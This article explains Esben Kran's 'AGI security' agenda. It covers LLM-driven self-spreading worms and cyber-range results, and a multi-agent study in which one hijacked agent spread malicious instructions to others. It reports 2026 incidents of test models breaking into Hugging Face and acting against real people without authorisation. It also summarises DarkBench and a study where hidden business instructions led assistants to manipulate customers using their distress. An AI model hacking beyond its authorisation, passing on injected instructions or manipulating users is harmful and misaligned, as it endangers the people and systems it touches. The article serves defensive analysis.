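# Esben Kran on AGI security: treating advanced AI risk as a security problem

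## What Kran means by AGI security and which attacks he expects

Esben Kran, an AI safety researcher and entrepreneur, uses "AGI security" to mean defences that society builds into its infrastructure, institutions and software from the start, before very capable AI arrives. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. The defences are meant to help computers, institutions and people withstand attacks that AI makes possible, or that an AI system starts on its own. This approach concerns everything around the AI system, while much research on AI's dangers concerns how to make the system itself behave well. Kran set the idea out at length in *AGI Security* (2025), a podcast interview from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology.

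Kran studied cognitive science. In a biography hosted by Apart Research, he says that he co-founded a small game studio, then compared 14 technologies by his potential impact in each and chose brain-computer interfaces because AI seemed too easy to misuse. He went to the Bay Area in 2022 to work in that industry but ended up talking to AI safety researchers, and noticed that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot was writing more than 15% of his code. He then founded Apart Research, a non-profit institute for AI safety research. The Foresight Institute's undated profile, *Esben Kran*, lists him as its co-founder and Co-Director, while Apart Research calls him "our previous CEO" in an appeal for funding. He may have stepped down as CEO and stayed on as co-director, the title the podcast's host used to introduce him in August 2025. He also founded Seldon Lab, an accelerator for companies working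 on AI safety and security.

### Security in the foundations

Kran describes most organisations' cybersecurity as a layer added on top of their systems or installed in the firmware, and run by an internal or external team. He told the Future of Life Institute that AGI security means putting protection into the foundations of everything people build, and he even speaks of rebuilding society's infrastructure. That infrastructure would have to cope with very advanced tool AI (AI for bounded tasks under human direction) and let people monitor and control general intelligences.

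This somewhat understates what cybersecurity already does. Security engineers have long wanted protection built into the design, and they already have "zero trust" architectures, which require proof of identity for every request instead of trusting whatever is inside the network. The more distinctive part of Kran's idea is that he wants the same built-in protection for institutions, for the information people receive and for the AI systems themselves.

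AGI security differs from alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. If a model does exactly what a fraudster wants, it is aligned in the narrow sense, but the fraudster's victims still need protection. A well-defended society could also survive some misaligned systems. The distinction is not sharp, however, because Kran counts the control and monitoring of general intelligences as part of security.

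For Kran, AGI security covers more than guarding a lab's model weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief could copy and run. He thinks every data centre that runs frontier AI must reach "SL5", the highest of the security levels he mentions, and he uses the $500 billion Stargate data-centre project to indicate the scale of investment needed. But securing data centres gives no protection against a model whose developer has already published the weights, and it does little to protect voters or bank customers.

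Kran also makes the stronger claim that AI is only useful if it is secure, and says it would be "ridiculous" to use insecure AI for any commercial or national-security purpose. This is doubtful as a prediction of what companies will do, and he partly concedes as much by adding that such use would only result from a race. The claim works better as a standard he thinks buyers and governments should hold AI to.

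### The attack surfaces

An attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can get at a system, a person or an institution. Kran's list includes computer systems, where malware spreads from machine to machine, and physical sites such as data centres, which need fences and monitoring as well as good software. He also includes people's judgement, and his example is someone who becomes infatuated with an AI girlfriend or boyfriend. Information streams are on the list because the companies that run AI systems can control what their users get to know. The list also covers democratic institutions, and he imagines very complex malware that compromises democracies and perhaps financial markets with them.

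Kran uses social media as his precedent for the last few attacks. He cites a post in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called social media algorithms the first misaligned AI, and he hopes the public's experience with them will carry over. Kran's own research includes DarkBench, a test for manipulative patterns in chatbots.

The word "attack" is used rather loosely here. When malware enters a hospital's network, there is an intruder and an owner who wants it out. When a company biases what its chatbot tells people, the supposed attacker owns the system. A lonely person can fall for an AI companion without anyone having planned it. Security engineers normally begin by identifying the adversary, which is hard to do in the last two cases. Those cases may belong on a list of harms from AI, but the tools of computer security won't necessarily help with them.

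Kran says individuals probably can't protect themselves today. He has talked with founders who want to sell "security as a service", in which AI does for an ordinary customer what a team of five might do for a very rich one. He expects this to cover only a few of the threats, and thinks much of the defence has to happen at the scale of a whole society.

### Sentware

Kran uses the word "sentware", short for "sentient malware", for malware that uses a language model to plan, adapt and manipulate people. He says his argument doesn't require the malware to feel anything, and he is concerned with how it behaves. It improves itself and gets better at breaking into computers, and it can also manipulate their users.

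Kran explains sentware by comparing it with NotPetya, which spread through company networks in 2017. He calls such programs "dumb malware" because they copy themselves by following very simple instructions. In the interview he puts the combined damage from NotPetya and other malware at over $100 billion. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, give over $10 billion for NotPetya alone, and note that a patch for the flaw it exploited had been available for months before it struck. The patch matters to Kran's argument because a fixed program has a fixed set of ways in, and defenders can stop it by closing them all. Sentware would assess each machine separately and try another approach if one failed, so patching a single flaw would still leave it other ways in.

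The countermeasures he sketches lean heavily on AI and cryptography:

- AI systems that screen what reaches a person and look for signs of an attack.
- Monitoring that can cut compromised parts of the internet off from the rest within milliseconds.
- Checks on a model while it is running.
- Technical limits tied to what a model is capable of, with cryptographic proofs of those capabilities.

Kran wants many independent parties and devices to run these defences, without a central controller. Most of the defences are still ideas, and he says they call for "pure innovation".

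A simpler remedy would be for the companies that provide the models to scan incoming requests and refuse those that look like steps in an attack. This works only as long as attackers need those companies, and Kran worries about open models. Once extremely capable ones are on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, an attacker who owns ten graphics processors can run one at home, and no provider sees the requests. Malware that carries a small open model doesn't even need the attacker's processors.

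### The forecast against the evidence

This was mostly a forecast when Kran gave the interview in August 2025. The closest thing to a direct test came in June 2026, when Guan and colleagues, mainly from the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, built a worm of this kind in a sealed virtual network. A worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to the next. This one used an open-weight language model small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and it kept running on the processors of the machines it captured. Weaker devices sent their queries to captured machines that could run the model.

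The network had 33 machines, including servers, Windows computers and smart devices, and the researchers had given them common, publicly known weaknesses. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, with no human steering. On average, the worm gained high-level access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 61.8% of the network. It also exploited three flaws that were disclosed after the model's training ended, by reading the public advisories during the run. Kran's point about providers holds here because the worm never contacted a commercial AI service, so no company received a request it could refuse.

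The researchers list most of the result's limits in their FAQ on the project. The network was flat, so every machine could reach every other. They call this a worst case and say that even basic segmentation would have cut the worm's reach substantially. The worm took about five days to reach half the network, slower than older worms, because each target takes hundreds of calls to the model. They gave it no means of hiding, and it left traces that ordinary network monitoring could pick up, though they warn that a real attacker could make it harder to detect. The worm targeted machines, not people, so the experiment did not test the manipulative half of Kran's definition. Reading new advisories is also at most a modest form of self-improvement.

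The frontier labs' models can do much more. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests them on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. It completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

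Eight months later, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results for a much harder network than that range, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke through without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth. The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

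The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models an advantage. A member of the public using the ordinary product would not get the same performance, and a company with alert defenders would be a harder target. But the jump from no successes with one model to complete success with its successors is hard to attribute to the setup error, unless the older model lacked that advantage. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

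The threat from sentware depends on how soon models that anyone can download reach this level of skill. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap held, open models as skilled as the Astra models would appear during 2027. AISI cautions that its measurement can't be used to predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in skill. An open model that skilled may also be far too large for malware to carry, so the worm's author would have to use a weaker one.

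Criminals and spies have been moving in the direction Kran described, but with simpler tools. In 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group identified the first malware families it had seen that call a language model while they run, including PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL. They used the model to write scripts on demand and to disguise their own code, and Google's analysts called the technique "still nascent". By September 2026 researchers had found CLOSEDQUORUM, which queries four different AI models before it picks its next action (TechSpot, *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself*, 2026). It is adaptive malware by most standards, but it relies on outside AI services. Their providers therefore still have some control over it, although each can cut off only its own model.

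AI has also sped up campaigns that people direct. In one 2026 case, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, attackers needed less than six hours to break into a cloud system with AI agents and have the agents prepare and run a large-scale theft of login details. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers going beyond simple prompting to deploy autonomous multi-agent frameworks. None of these cases is a worm that carries its own model and spreads by itself among real victims. The skill such a worm needs exists in the laboratory, and attackers already use several of the worm's parts.

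Kran's definition also covers harm that an AI system initiates, and incidents of this kind occurred in 2026. A model that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills, with deployment safeguards deliberately turned off, broke into Hugging Face. During an AISI evaluation, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In both cases the agents were in the middle of a hacking test, which makes their behaviour easier to explain. On Kran's argument, outside organisations should still have defences ready for such events.

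Some defenders are less worried, including McBroom (2026), who argues in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* that existing tools stop AI-written malware before it executes because they analyse how a program behaves and don't depend on recognising its code. McBroom works for Unit 42, the research arm of a company that sells such tools, which is a reason to discount the claim somewhat. The argument is still sensible, and it agrees with what the Toronto group saw. Their worm's code was new to each target, but its behaviour left a consistent trail. The argument doesn't show how well those tools would work against an attacker who can watch what gets blocked and change the malware's behaviour in response.

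### The expensive internet

Kran draws an economic conclusion from all this, which he calls the expensive internet hypothesis. Attacks now happen occasionally, but he expects a world of "attacks as default instead of attacks as occurrence", in which every online interaction has a high probability of being hostile and people have to treat it that way. Anyone who runs software with a security hole should likewise assume that somebody will exploit it. The Toronto worm lends this some support, since it could take in new flaws within hours of their disclosure, while many organisations need weeks to patch.

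Kran gives the example of an email inbox. He estimates that perhaps 5 of every 20 messages today are junk, and one or two in 100 are scams. In the future he describes, the scams draw on everything the internet holds about the recipient. The recipient's own AI then has to investigate each message, check where the links lead, contain the attack and possibly strike back. Receiving an email might then cost 4 cents, compared with a tiny fraction of a cent today. Someone who gets 100 emails a day would pay $4 a day, or $1,460 a year. A company with 1,000 such employees would pay $1.46 million a year.

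Kran gives no working for the 4 cents, so the figure is best read as an illustration. It also assumes that every message gets the full investigation, but a cheap filter could check everything first and send on only the doubtful cases. If the filter costs *f* cents per message and passes on a share *q*, the average message costs *f* + 4*q* cents. With a nearly free filter that passes on one message in ten, checking 100 emails a day would cost about $146 a year instead of $1,460. Mail from a known contact with a valid cryptographic signature could skip the full investigation, though this would miss attacks sent from a contact's compromised account.

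How good the cheap filter has to be depends on how common attacks are. If an attack that reaches the reader does $100 of damage on average, counting those the reader ignores, a 4-cent check is worth its price whenever more than 1 message in 2,500 is an attack. At roughly today's rate of one scam per 100 messages, the cheap filter has to catch about 96% of scams before the remaining mail can skip that check. If half of all messages were attacks, it would have to catch about 99.96%. The attacks would also be harder to catch, because each would look like a message the recipient was expecting.

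So the objection lowers Kran's number a lot under present conditions, but much less under the conditions he predicts. His hypothesis depends on two unknowns: how much of the traffic is hostile, and whether a test that uses little compute can still distinguish hostile messages from genuine ones.

The email example leaves out the attacker's costs. Someone has to run a model to personalise each scam, and if that costs a few cents per attempt, mass mailing people who almost never pay would stop being profitable. That would limit the share of hostile messages. Attackers who steal computing power can avoid this limit, while defenders still have to pay for their own. The Toronto worm, for example, ran on its victims' hardware, so each new infection cost the attacker nothing.

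## Layered and distributed defence in a world of many AI agents

If hostile traffic becomes normal, somebody has to do all the checking, and the obvious candidate is the state. Kran thinks this would lead to a surveillance state. His argument for spreading the work, from the Future of Life Institute interview, has four steps:

1. Powerful AI gives individuals the means to do great harm, for example by helping them make bioweapons or explosives.
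2. A central authority that wants to prevent this has to watch everyone closely.
3. Such an authority needs a lot of trust and has to be extremely competent, and everything depends on it.
4. Many independent parties should therefore carry out the defence.

The cyber results of 2026 support the first step. That step is less certain for biological weapons, because instructions don't supply materials, equipment or laboratory practice, and governments can control some of those without reading anyone's messages.

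For the second step, Kran compares AI with terrorism after 2001, when governments justified surveillance by pointing to the growing number of terrorists. He expects fewer but much more powerful terrorists in future, which would make governments want to look more deeply into everyone's life. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100 million people use a capable model and ten of them are planning an attack. A monitor that catches all ten would also flag about 100,000 innocent people, even if it wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. Investigators would need to know much more about everyone flagged to find the ten. Governments can also try to prevent attacks by restricting chips, models or laboratory supplies instead of monitoring people, and Kran accepts this for chips.

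The worry behind the third step is older than Kran's work. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a Foresight Institute paper by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann on decentralised ways to reduce risk, opens with James Madison's remark that a government must control the governed and then itself. Kran pictures central control as a single server on government grounds that is responsible for all security. Real governments can do better, with courts, inspectors and separate agencies that guard against abuse, but these checks help less if an intruder gets into a database that covers everybody.

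The fourth step is the weakest. Distributed defence mostly protects targets, so it can replace surveillance only where someone can stop the harm at the target. A filter can block a scam, but no software on one person's computer can stop a neighbour from growing a pathogen. Kran proposes putting limits on the models, including zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing anything else. A developer might prove that a model scored below a danger threshold while keeping its weights secret. This would protect privacy, but it only covers developers who cooperate. Anyone who runs an open model at home can remove the checks, and Kran offers little alternative to surveillance in that case.

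### The janky internet and the chokepoints

Gus Docker, who hosted the interview, doubted that the internet is a good model. He called it "very janky", a complex system that random people all over the world maintain. He also said that many listeners would prefer something like the Manhattan Project, with secrecy and strict government control.

Kran replied that distributed security is the safer option by default once open models are public, and that the internet is sturdier than people think. As evidence, he described an attacker who spends years becoming a core contributor to important open-source software, only for others to catch the attack at the last moment. This fits the XZ Utils case of 2024, in which Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found a backdoor in the widely used compression tool after noticing that remote logins had become about half a second slower. Open code helped him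 trace the cause, but luck played a large part, so the case supports Docker's position about as well as Kran's.

Another difficulty is that many owners often run the same code. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organisation RAND, looked at OpenSSL, a leading implementation of the protocol that encrypts most internet traffic. Over nine years, researchers reported 21 high-severity flaws in it. Thousands of companies ran their own servers but shared one OpenSSL flaw, Heartbleed, and many systems remained open to attack long after a patch existed.

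Kran thinks distributed security works better for a system with hundreds of thousands of devices, but that a handful of companies are much easier to govern centrally. His examples of such companies are ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print advanced chips; TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of those chips; and Nvidia, which designs many of them. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute made a similar case at a San Francisco workshop in May 2024, where Kran also spoke. According to the Foresight Institute's *2024 AGI:Cryptography, Security, and Multipolar Scenarios Workshop* (2024), Aguirre argued that governments can control the limited supply chain for AI hardware more easily than software, which spreads without effort. He wanted international agreements enforced cryptographically in the hardware, and compared this to the way an owner can disable a stolen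 iPhone.

In August 2025 Kran thought this option would last for the next couple of years. China was already developing alternatives to these suppliers, and he expected the option to shrink as more capable open models appeared. Controlling new chips doesn't stop people from running models they have already downloaded on chips they own. AISI found only a short lag between open and closed models on cyber tasks, which suggests that time for this option is running out. Knowledge spreads too, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away some of the methods that improve AI systems. But somebody with ten graphics processors still can't train a frontier model, so the chokepoints would still help somewhat to slow the next generation.

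### When layers fail together

In security engineering, "defence in depth" means using several layers of protection so that one failure does not bring down the whole system. Docker raised the idea in the interview as a natural part of Kran's plan. It helps more if the layers fail independently.

Suppose there are three layers and each misses 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attacks get through all three, which is 10 out of 10,000. Now suppose a shared flaw defeats all three layers in 2% of cases, and the layers work as before in the other 98%. The share becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%, and 210 attacks succeed. Adding a fourth layer with the same flaw lowers this to 201, whereas keeping three layers and halving the rate of shared failure to 1% lowers it to 110.

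This matters for Kran because many of his defences rely on AI. An email filter, a personal assistant and a bank's fraud detector might all run on the same model, and then one well-worded message could fool all three. Buying models from different companies should help, but perhaps less than expected, since the companies train on overlapping data with similar methods. The 2% in the example also assumes that attackers don't know about the flaw. Once they find it, they will use it in every attack. A better approach would combine AI with defences that fail in other ways, such as cryptographic signatures, spending limits and a phone call to check a large payment.

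Spreading defence over many parties can make things worse if an attacker only has to beat one of them. If 100 organisations each have an independent 1% chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance that at least one suffers one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Society can cope with that if the damage stays inside the organisations breached, but not if one breach opens the way to everything else.

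In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Otto and SammyDMartin (2025) discuss defence against AI systems capable of taking over. They argue that an attacker who wins decisively in one domain, such as cybersecurity or biosecurity, can break the entire defensive framework. They also point out that defenders have to obey laws that a hostile AI can ignore. Their scenario is more extreme than most of Kran's, but his plan still needs an answer to this problem, and the most plausible one is to build barriers between systems.

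His decentralised monitoring, which would disconnect compromised parts of the internet, is a step in that direction. Such a system needs a way to determine which alarms are genuine. If the devices vote, an attacker who controls enough of them can hide an attack or disconnect a healthy network. The Toronto worm captured enough of its test network, on average, to win a simple majority vote.

### Kran's precedents

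Web encryption is Kran's favourite precedent. He says governments wanted to outlaw it so they could keep watching communications, but banks needed it to secure their transactions and had the lobbying power to get their way. Today HTTPS, the encrypted connection between a browser and a website, makes every computer part of the web's security.

The history is more complicated than Kran suggests. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption as if they were weapons, but never banned encryption at home. In 1993 it also promoted the Clipper chip, which would have let the authorities obtain the keys. Banks did matter, and they got easier export terms than most, but software companies, cryptographers and civil-liberties groups also fought the restrictions, and the government relaxed most of them by 2000. Kran places the spread of web encryption in the 1980s, before the web existed. Netscape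 developed the protocol behind HTTPS in the mid-1990s, largely to make online shopping safe. His main point still holds, because commercial demand did help to defeat central control. He sees similar pressure now, as chief executives want AI everywhere but compliance departments block it because nobody will insure it.

HTTPS is also less distributed than Kran suggests. Browsers rely on a limited number of certificate authorities to vouch for websites, and traditionally any one of them could vouch for any site. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued themselves a false certificate for Google, which someone then used to spy on people in Iran. HTTPS also requires almost no effort from its users, whereas Kran imagines a future in which every middle-school pupil learns basic cryptography, partly to know which undersea cables to trust. A defence that requires this much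 of ordinary people will probably spread more slowly.

His second example is the AI Labyrinth from Cloudflare, a company that handles a large share of web traffic. Website owners can ask crawlers, the bots that collect web pages, to stay away by posting a notice. Kran says AI companies ignore these notices, so Cloudflare sends their bots into a maze of fake, worthless data, which makes scraping expensive.

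He gets the purpose right but some details wrong. Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) describes a tool that website owners have to switch on. The decoy pages, which an AI model writes in advance, are irrelevant to the site rather than false. Cloudflare based them on real scientific facts to avoid spreading misinformation. Hidden links lead suspected bots to these pages, and a visitor who goes four links deep is almost certainly a bot. Cloudflare uses this behaviour to recognise the same bots elsewhere. It had found that blocking a bot outright alerts the operator, who then changes tactics.

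The labyrinth uses up attackers' resources, which helps if defence is about to get more expensive. But bot operators may learn to spot the decoys, and the tool depends on one company seeing a great deal of traffic. This makes it a central defence with many customers, the kind of single point of failure that Kran wants to avoid. In November 2025, a faulty file in the company's bot-detection system took many websites offline for several hours.

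Data centres are a case where he does want heavy protection in a few places. In the interview he said that a data centre at SL3 should already be secure against national adversaries. RAND, whose researchers defined these levels, set SL3 lower:

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Independent security layers |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-level hackers | 4 |
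| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

So protection against states begins at SL4, and Kran's SL5 requirement is very demanding on this scale. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. SL5 keeps weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, and companies needed more research before they could serve customers at that level. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation.

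In *Security*, an undated talk from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimates that most frontier labs were only just finishing SL2. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach SL5. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) starts with measures that take years, such as building facilities and buying hardware, to keep SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Kran's target therefore has serious supporters, but frontier models will run in less secure buildings for at least some years.

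### Agents that make deals with each other

Even well-protected AI systems can cause trouble when they interact. Kran's talk at the 2024 workshop was about "multipolar" AGI, meaning many powerful AI systems under different control. In the Foresight Institute summary, he stresses coordination between AI labs and between countries, because AGI development was concentrated in a few places. This is closer to the chokepoint argument than to the decentralised internet he described a year later. Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told the same workshop that a multipolar world could bring more varied defences and faster innovation, but also an arms race and conflicting regulations.

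Kran also joined a working group there on cyber defence. It proposed a research group to forecast how cyber risks would develop, and AI tools to find flaws in open-source software and write patches. The tools would help with the OpenSSL problem, since one patch protects everyone who installs it.

By 2025 he had a more specific picture of how agents might deal with each other. They would write agreements in English, as people do, and software would enforce them. He mentions an earlier simulation in which agents could sign contracts and the environment punished violations. People mostly keep contracts because they expect to deal with each other again and because they face consequences if they don't, and agents would need both conditions too.

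Dean Tribble of the software company Agoric described a stricter version at the 2024 workshop. In his smart contracts, the agreement is code, and running the code enforces it. Kran's version is more flexible but harder to enforce. If one agent promises another "good data by Friday", software can check the date and withhold payment, but somebody still has to judge whether the data is good. If an AI does the judging, the losing side has a reason to manipulate it.

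Kran sees early steps in two existing protocols, Google's Agent2Agent and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol. He says they ensure that agents can communicate only in specific, monitorable ways that are neither coercive nor manipulative, though he adds that this needs a lot of controls. The protocols actually do much less. Agent2Agent gives agents from different companies a common way to find each other, exchange messages and hand over tasks. The Model Context Protocol mainly connects an AI application to tools and data. Both standardise the format of messages and support access controls, which makes logging easier. Neither checks what messages mean, so a correctly formatted message can still contain a threat or a lie.

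Researchers have started to add some of the missing parts. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes BlockA2A, which gives agents verifiable identities, keeps tamper-resistant records of their exchanges and uses smart contracts. These features make it possible to hold an agent accountable and revoke its access. BlockA2A is closer to what Kran has in mind, but it can't detect manipulative arguments.

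Kran is the last of seven authors on *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025), which simulated AI agents working together on shared goals. In the simulations, an attacker took over one agent and used it to corrupt the rest. Malicious instructions spread from agent to agent, reaching some that had no contact with the first.

The researchers tested two versions each of two defences: a general safety instruction and a "vaccine", which is a false memory of having safely handled a malicious request. Both defences reduced the spread of malicious instructions and how often agents carried them out, but they also tended to make agents worse at working together. This loss is the "tax" in the paper's title. It probably occurs because agents that learn to distrust strange requests also refuse some useful ones. The results come from simulations with simple defences, so they don't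 show that every defence must reduce cooperation.

A simple model shows why the problem could grow with the size of the group. Let *R* be the average number of other agents that each compromised agent corrupts. If *R* is below 1, one compromised agent leads to about 1/(1 − *R*) compromised agents in total, counting itself, which is two if *R* is 0.5 and ten if *R* is 0.9. If *R* is above 1, the attack can keep spreading until it runs short of targets. If a compromised agent contacts 20 others, its chance of corrupting each one must be below 5% to keep *R* under 1. With 200 contacts, the chance must be below 0.5%. Agents with more contacts therefore have to be much more suspicious, and the tax may rise as a result.

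*Cowpox* (Wu et al., 2025) presents a defence designed to reduce *R* directly. The defence generates a "cure" sample and distributes it among agents that process images and text, which makes them immune before the attack reaches them. Wu et al. prove that the defence makes the group more robust under their assumptions, and their experiments support this. The result is good evidence for Kran's distributed approach, because the protection spreads through the group in much the same way as the attack.

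It is unclear whether this works for large groups of agents with different owners. The 2026 *Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* lists secure coordination at scale as an open problem when nobody can assume that the agents are trustworthy or their messages tightly controlled. One system it covers, GUARDIAN, maps how agents interact over time and flags patterns that look like collusion. To do that across companies, somebody would need to see which agents talk to each other. Because the agents work for people, this would bring back some of the surveillance that Kran wants to avoid.

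## Why Kran wants independent organisations beside the frontier labs

Kran doesn't expect the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, to build most of these defences. When Docker asked him whether private funding could meet the need for security, he replied that the problem was mostly the incentives behind the funding, not the amount. Labs and data-centre investors make money from stronger models and the computing power to run them. He told the Future of Life Institute that security is "not what they will earn money on". He adds that his friends inside the labs focus on their own specialities and assume that others have the larger problem under control.

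Kran's example of the pressure is Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. He says it readily gave out dangerous information when it was new. He thinks xAI fixed this after people complained publicly, which suggests that outside scrutiny can work.

Kran is right about the incentives, but he overstates them. A lab loses money if a competitor steals its model, so it has some reason to pay for security, but it bears only part of the damage. Suppose a theft would cost the lab $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion. A measure that lowers the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point saves the lab an average of $10 million a year and society, including the lab, $100 million. If the measure costs $50 million a year, the lab has no financial reason to buy it, even though it would save society twice what it costs.

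Customers can change this calculation, as Kran himself points out. The compliance departments that block AI for lack of insurance also fear that a chatbot will make a legally binding promise, such as agreeing to sell a car. He thinks these buyers need something neutral that technical experts can check, instead of a supplier's word. In the example above, the $50 million measure pays for itself if it brings the lab more than $40 million a year in extra profit. But buyers mostly pay to protect themselves. A bank will insist that a model keeps its data private, but it has much less reason to pay for safeguards against a stranger using the same model to make a weapon.

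### DarkBench

Kran also thinks that customers explain why some chatbots manipulate people less than others. His evidence comes from Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, who tested 14 models from five companies for "dark patterns". The term comes from web design, where it means tricks that get users to act against their own intentions. The researchers wrote sample prompts for six kinds of behaviour, used language models to generate more, and reviewed the results until they had 660. Each model answered every prompt once. Three AI judges then marked all 9,240 answers, with these average results:

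| Behaviour | What counts | GPT-4o as judge | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing a text's meaning while rewriting or summarising it | 79% | 66% | 49% |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship with the user | 77% | 73% | 49% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content | 55% | 50% | 56% |
| Anthropomorphisation | Posing as a person with feelings or experiences | 35% | 40% | 18% |
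| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% | 19% | 15% |
| Sycophancy | Bending the truth to support the user's beliefs | 13% | 8% | 4% |
| Average | | 48% | 43% | 32% |

The paper's headline figure of 48% matches the results from GPT-4o, the strictest judge. The average across all three judges is 41%. The researchers had three people label a sample of answers. GPT-4o's labels agreed almost perfectly with theirs on harmful generation but only moderately on sneaking, the behaviour it flagged most often. Its 79% for sneaking is therefore one of the less reliable numbers in the table.

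The differences between developers are more reliable. All four of Anthropic's Claude models scored lower than every other model, whichever judge did the marking. With GPT-4o as judge, they scored 30% to 36%, while the other ten models scored 48% to 61%. Models from the same company also tended to have similar scores, and Kran and colleagues suggest that the scores may reflect each company's values, policies and attitude to safety.

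The researchers wrote the prompts to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates don't describe ordinary conversations. In one typical user-retention prompt, a person who has had a terrible day and has nobody to talk to asks the chatbot to be a friend. A warm reply could count against the model, though many people would call it kind. The brand-bias prompts include questions such as which chatbot is best. GPT-4 showed the most brand bias, at 64%, but it was among the best models of its time, so recommending it was not always dishonest. Kran's own example in the interview is Meta's Llama, which scored 26% with the strictest judge and 7% with the other two.

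The test also can't show what a developer intended, so the paper's abstract goes further than the test can support when it says that some models are "explicitly designed" to favor their developers' products. The researchers also couldn't systematically test the private instructions that companies add to their chatbots. *CogManip* (2026) criticises tests of this kind for using single exchanges when real manipulation can build up over a conversation, and *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) notes that most such studies don't examine how users experience the behaviour.

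DarkBench is a good example of what outsiders can contribute, because they can put the same questions to competing companies' models and publish the results. The project began at one of Apart Research's research sprints, and Apart and the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, paid for it. Kran and colleagues gave a talk on it at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Apart also received a grant from the Foresight Institute to measure how well language models can carry out cyberattacks, and Kran co-wrote a test of this ability that uses 15 realistic servers.

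### What newer models do

*DarkBench+*, a follow-up by Liu, Jing and colleagues from the China People's Police University, tested nearly 40 newer and older models with 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English, and widened the list to ten behaviours. The average rate in English was about 29%, against DarkBench's 48%. Most of the apparent improvement probably comes from the new questions and judges, since the rate for Llama 3 70B, whose published weights don't change, fell from 61% in the first test to 30% in the second.

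Some of the detailed results look more persistent. User retention stayed at about 75%, while anthropomorphisation almost disappeared. Claude Opus 4 again had the lowest overall rate, at about 12% in English with reasoning on, and Google's open model Gemma 3 27B had the highest, at about 44%. OpenAI's o3 had a rate of 19%, so a company that sells heavily to consumers can get fairly close to Anthropic.

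Kran says that OpenAI has an incentive to make chatbots seem human because it sells to the public, while Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, which don't want a model that manipulates their users into liking its developer. Docker found this explanation persuasive, but it leaves out the possibility that a business might want the model to manipulate users for the business's own benefit.

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving 15 models the role of a company's website assistant in 540 everyday situations, such as a traveller choosing between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund. They first recorded which option each model recommended without being told to favour either. Then they added an instruction, hidden from the customer, to promote the other option.

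Fourteen of the 15 models followed the instruction. The nine open models pushed the promoted option in 13.9% of replies without the instruction and 54.1% with it. When the instruction also offered points for success and told the assistant to think about the customer's fears, the share rose to 69.3%. Twelve of the 15 models also used customers' distress or money troubles as an argument. One cited a traveller's shortage of cash as a reason to take the smaller voucher.

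The exception was GPT-6.1-sol from OpenAI, the company Kran uses as his example of risky consumer incentives. It pushed the promoted option in at most 2.1% of replies, although an older OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, complied 66.9% of the time. The study doesn't include Anthropic's models or show how often real businesses give such instructions, but it does show that selling to businesses won't by itself produce honest assistants, and that at least one developer can make a model refuse.

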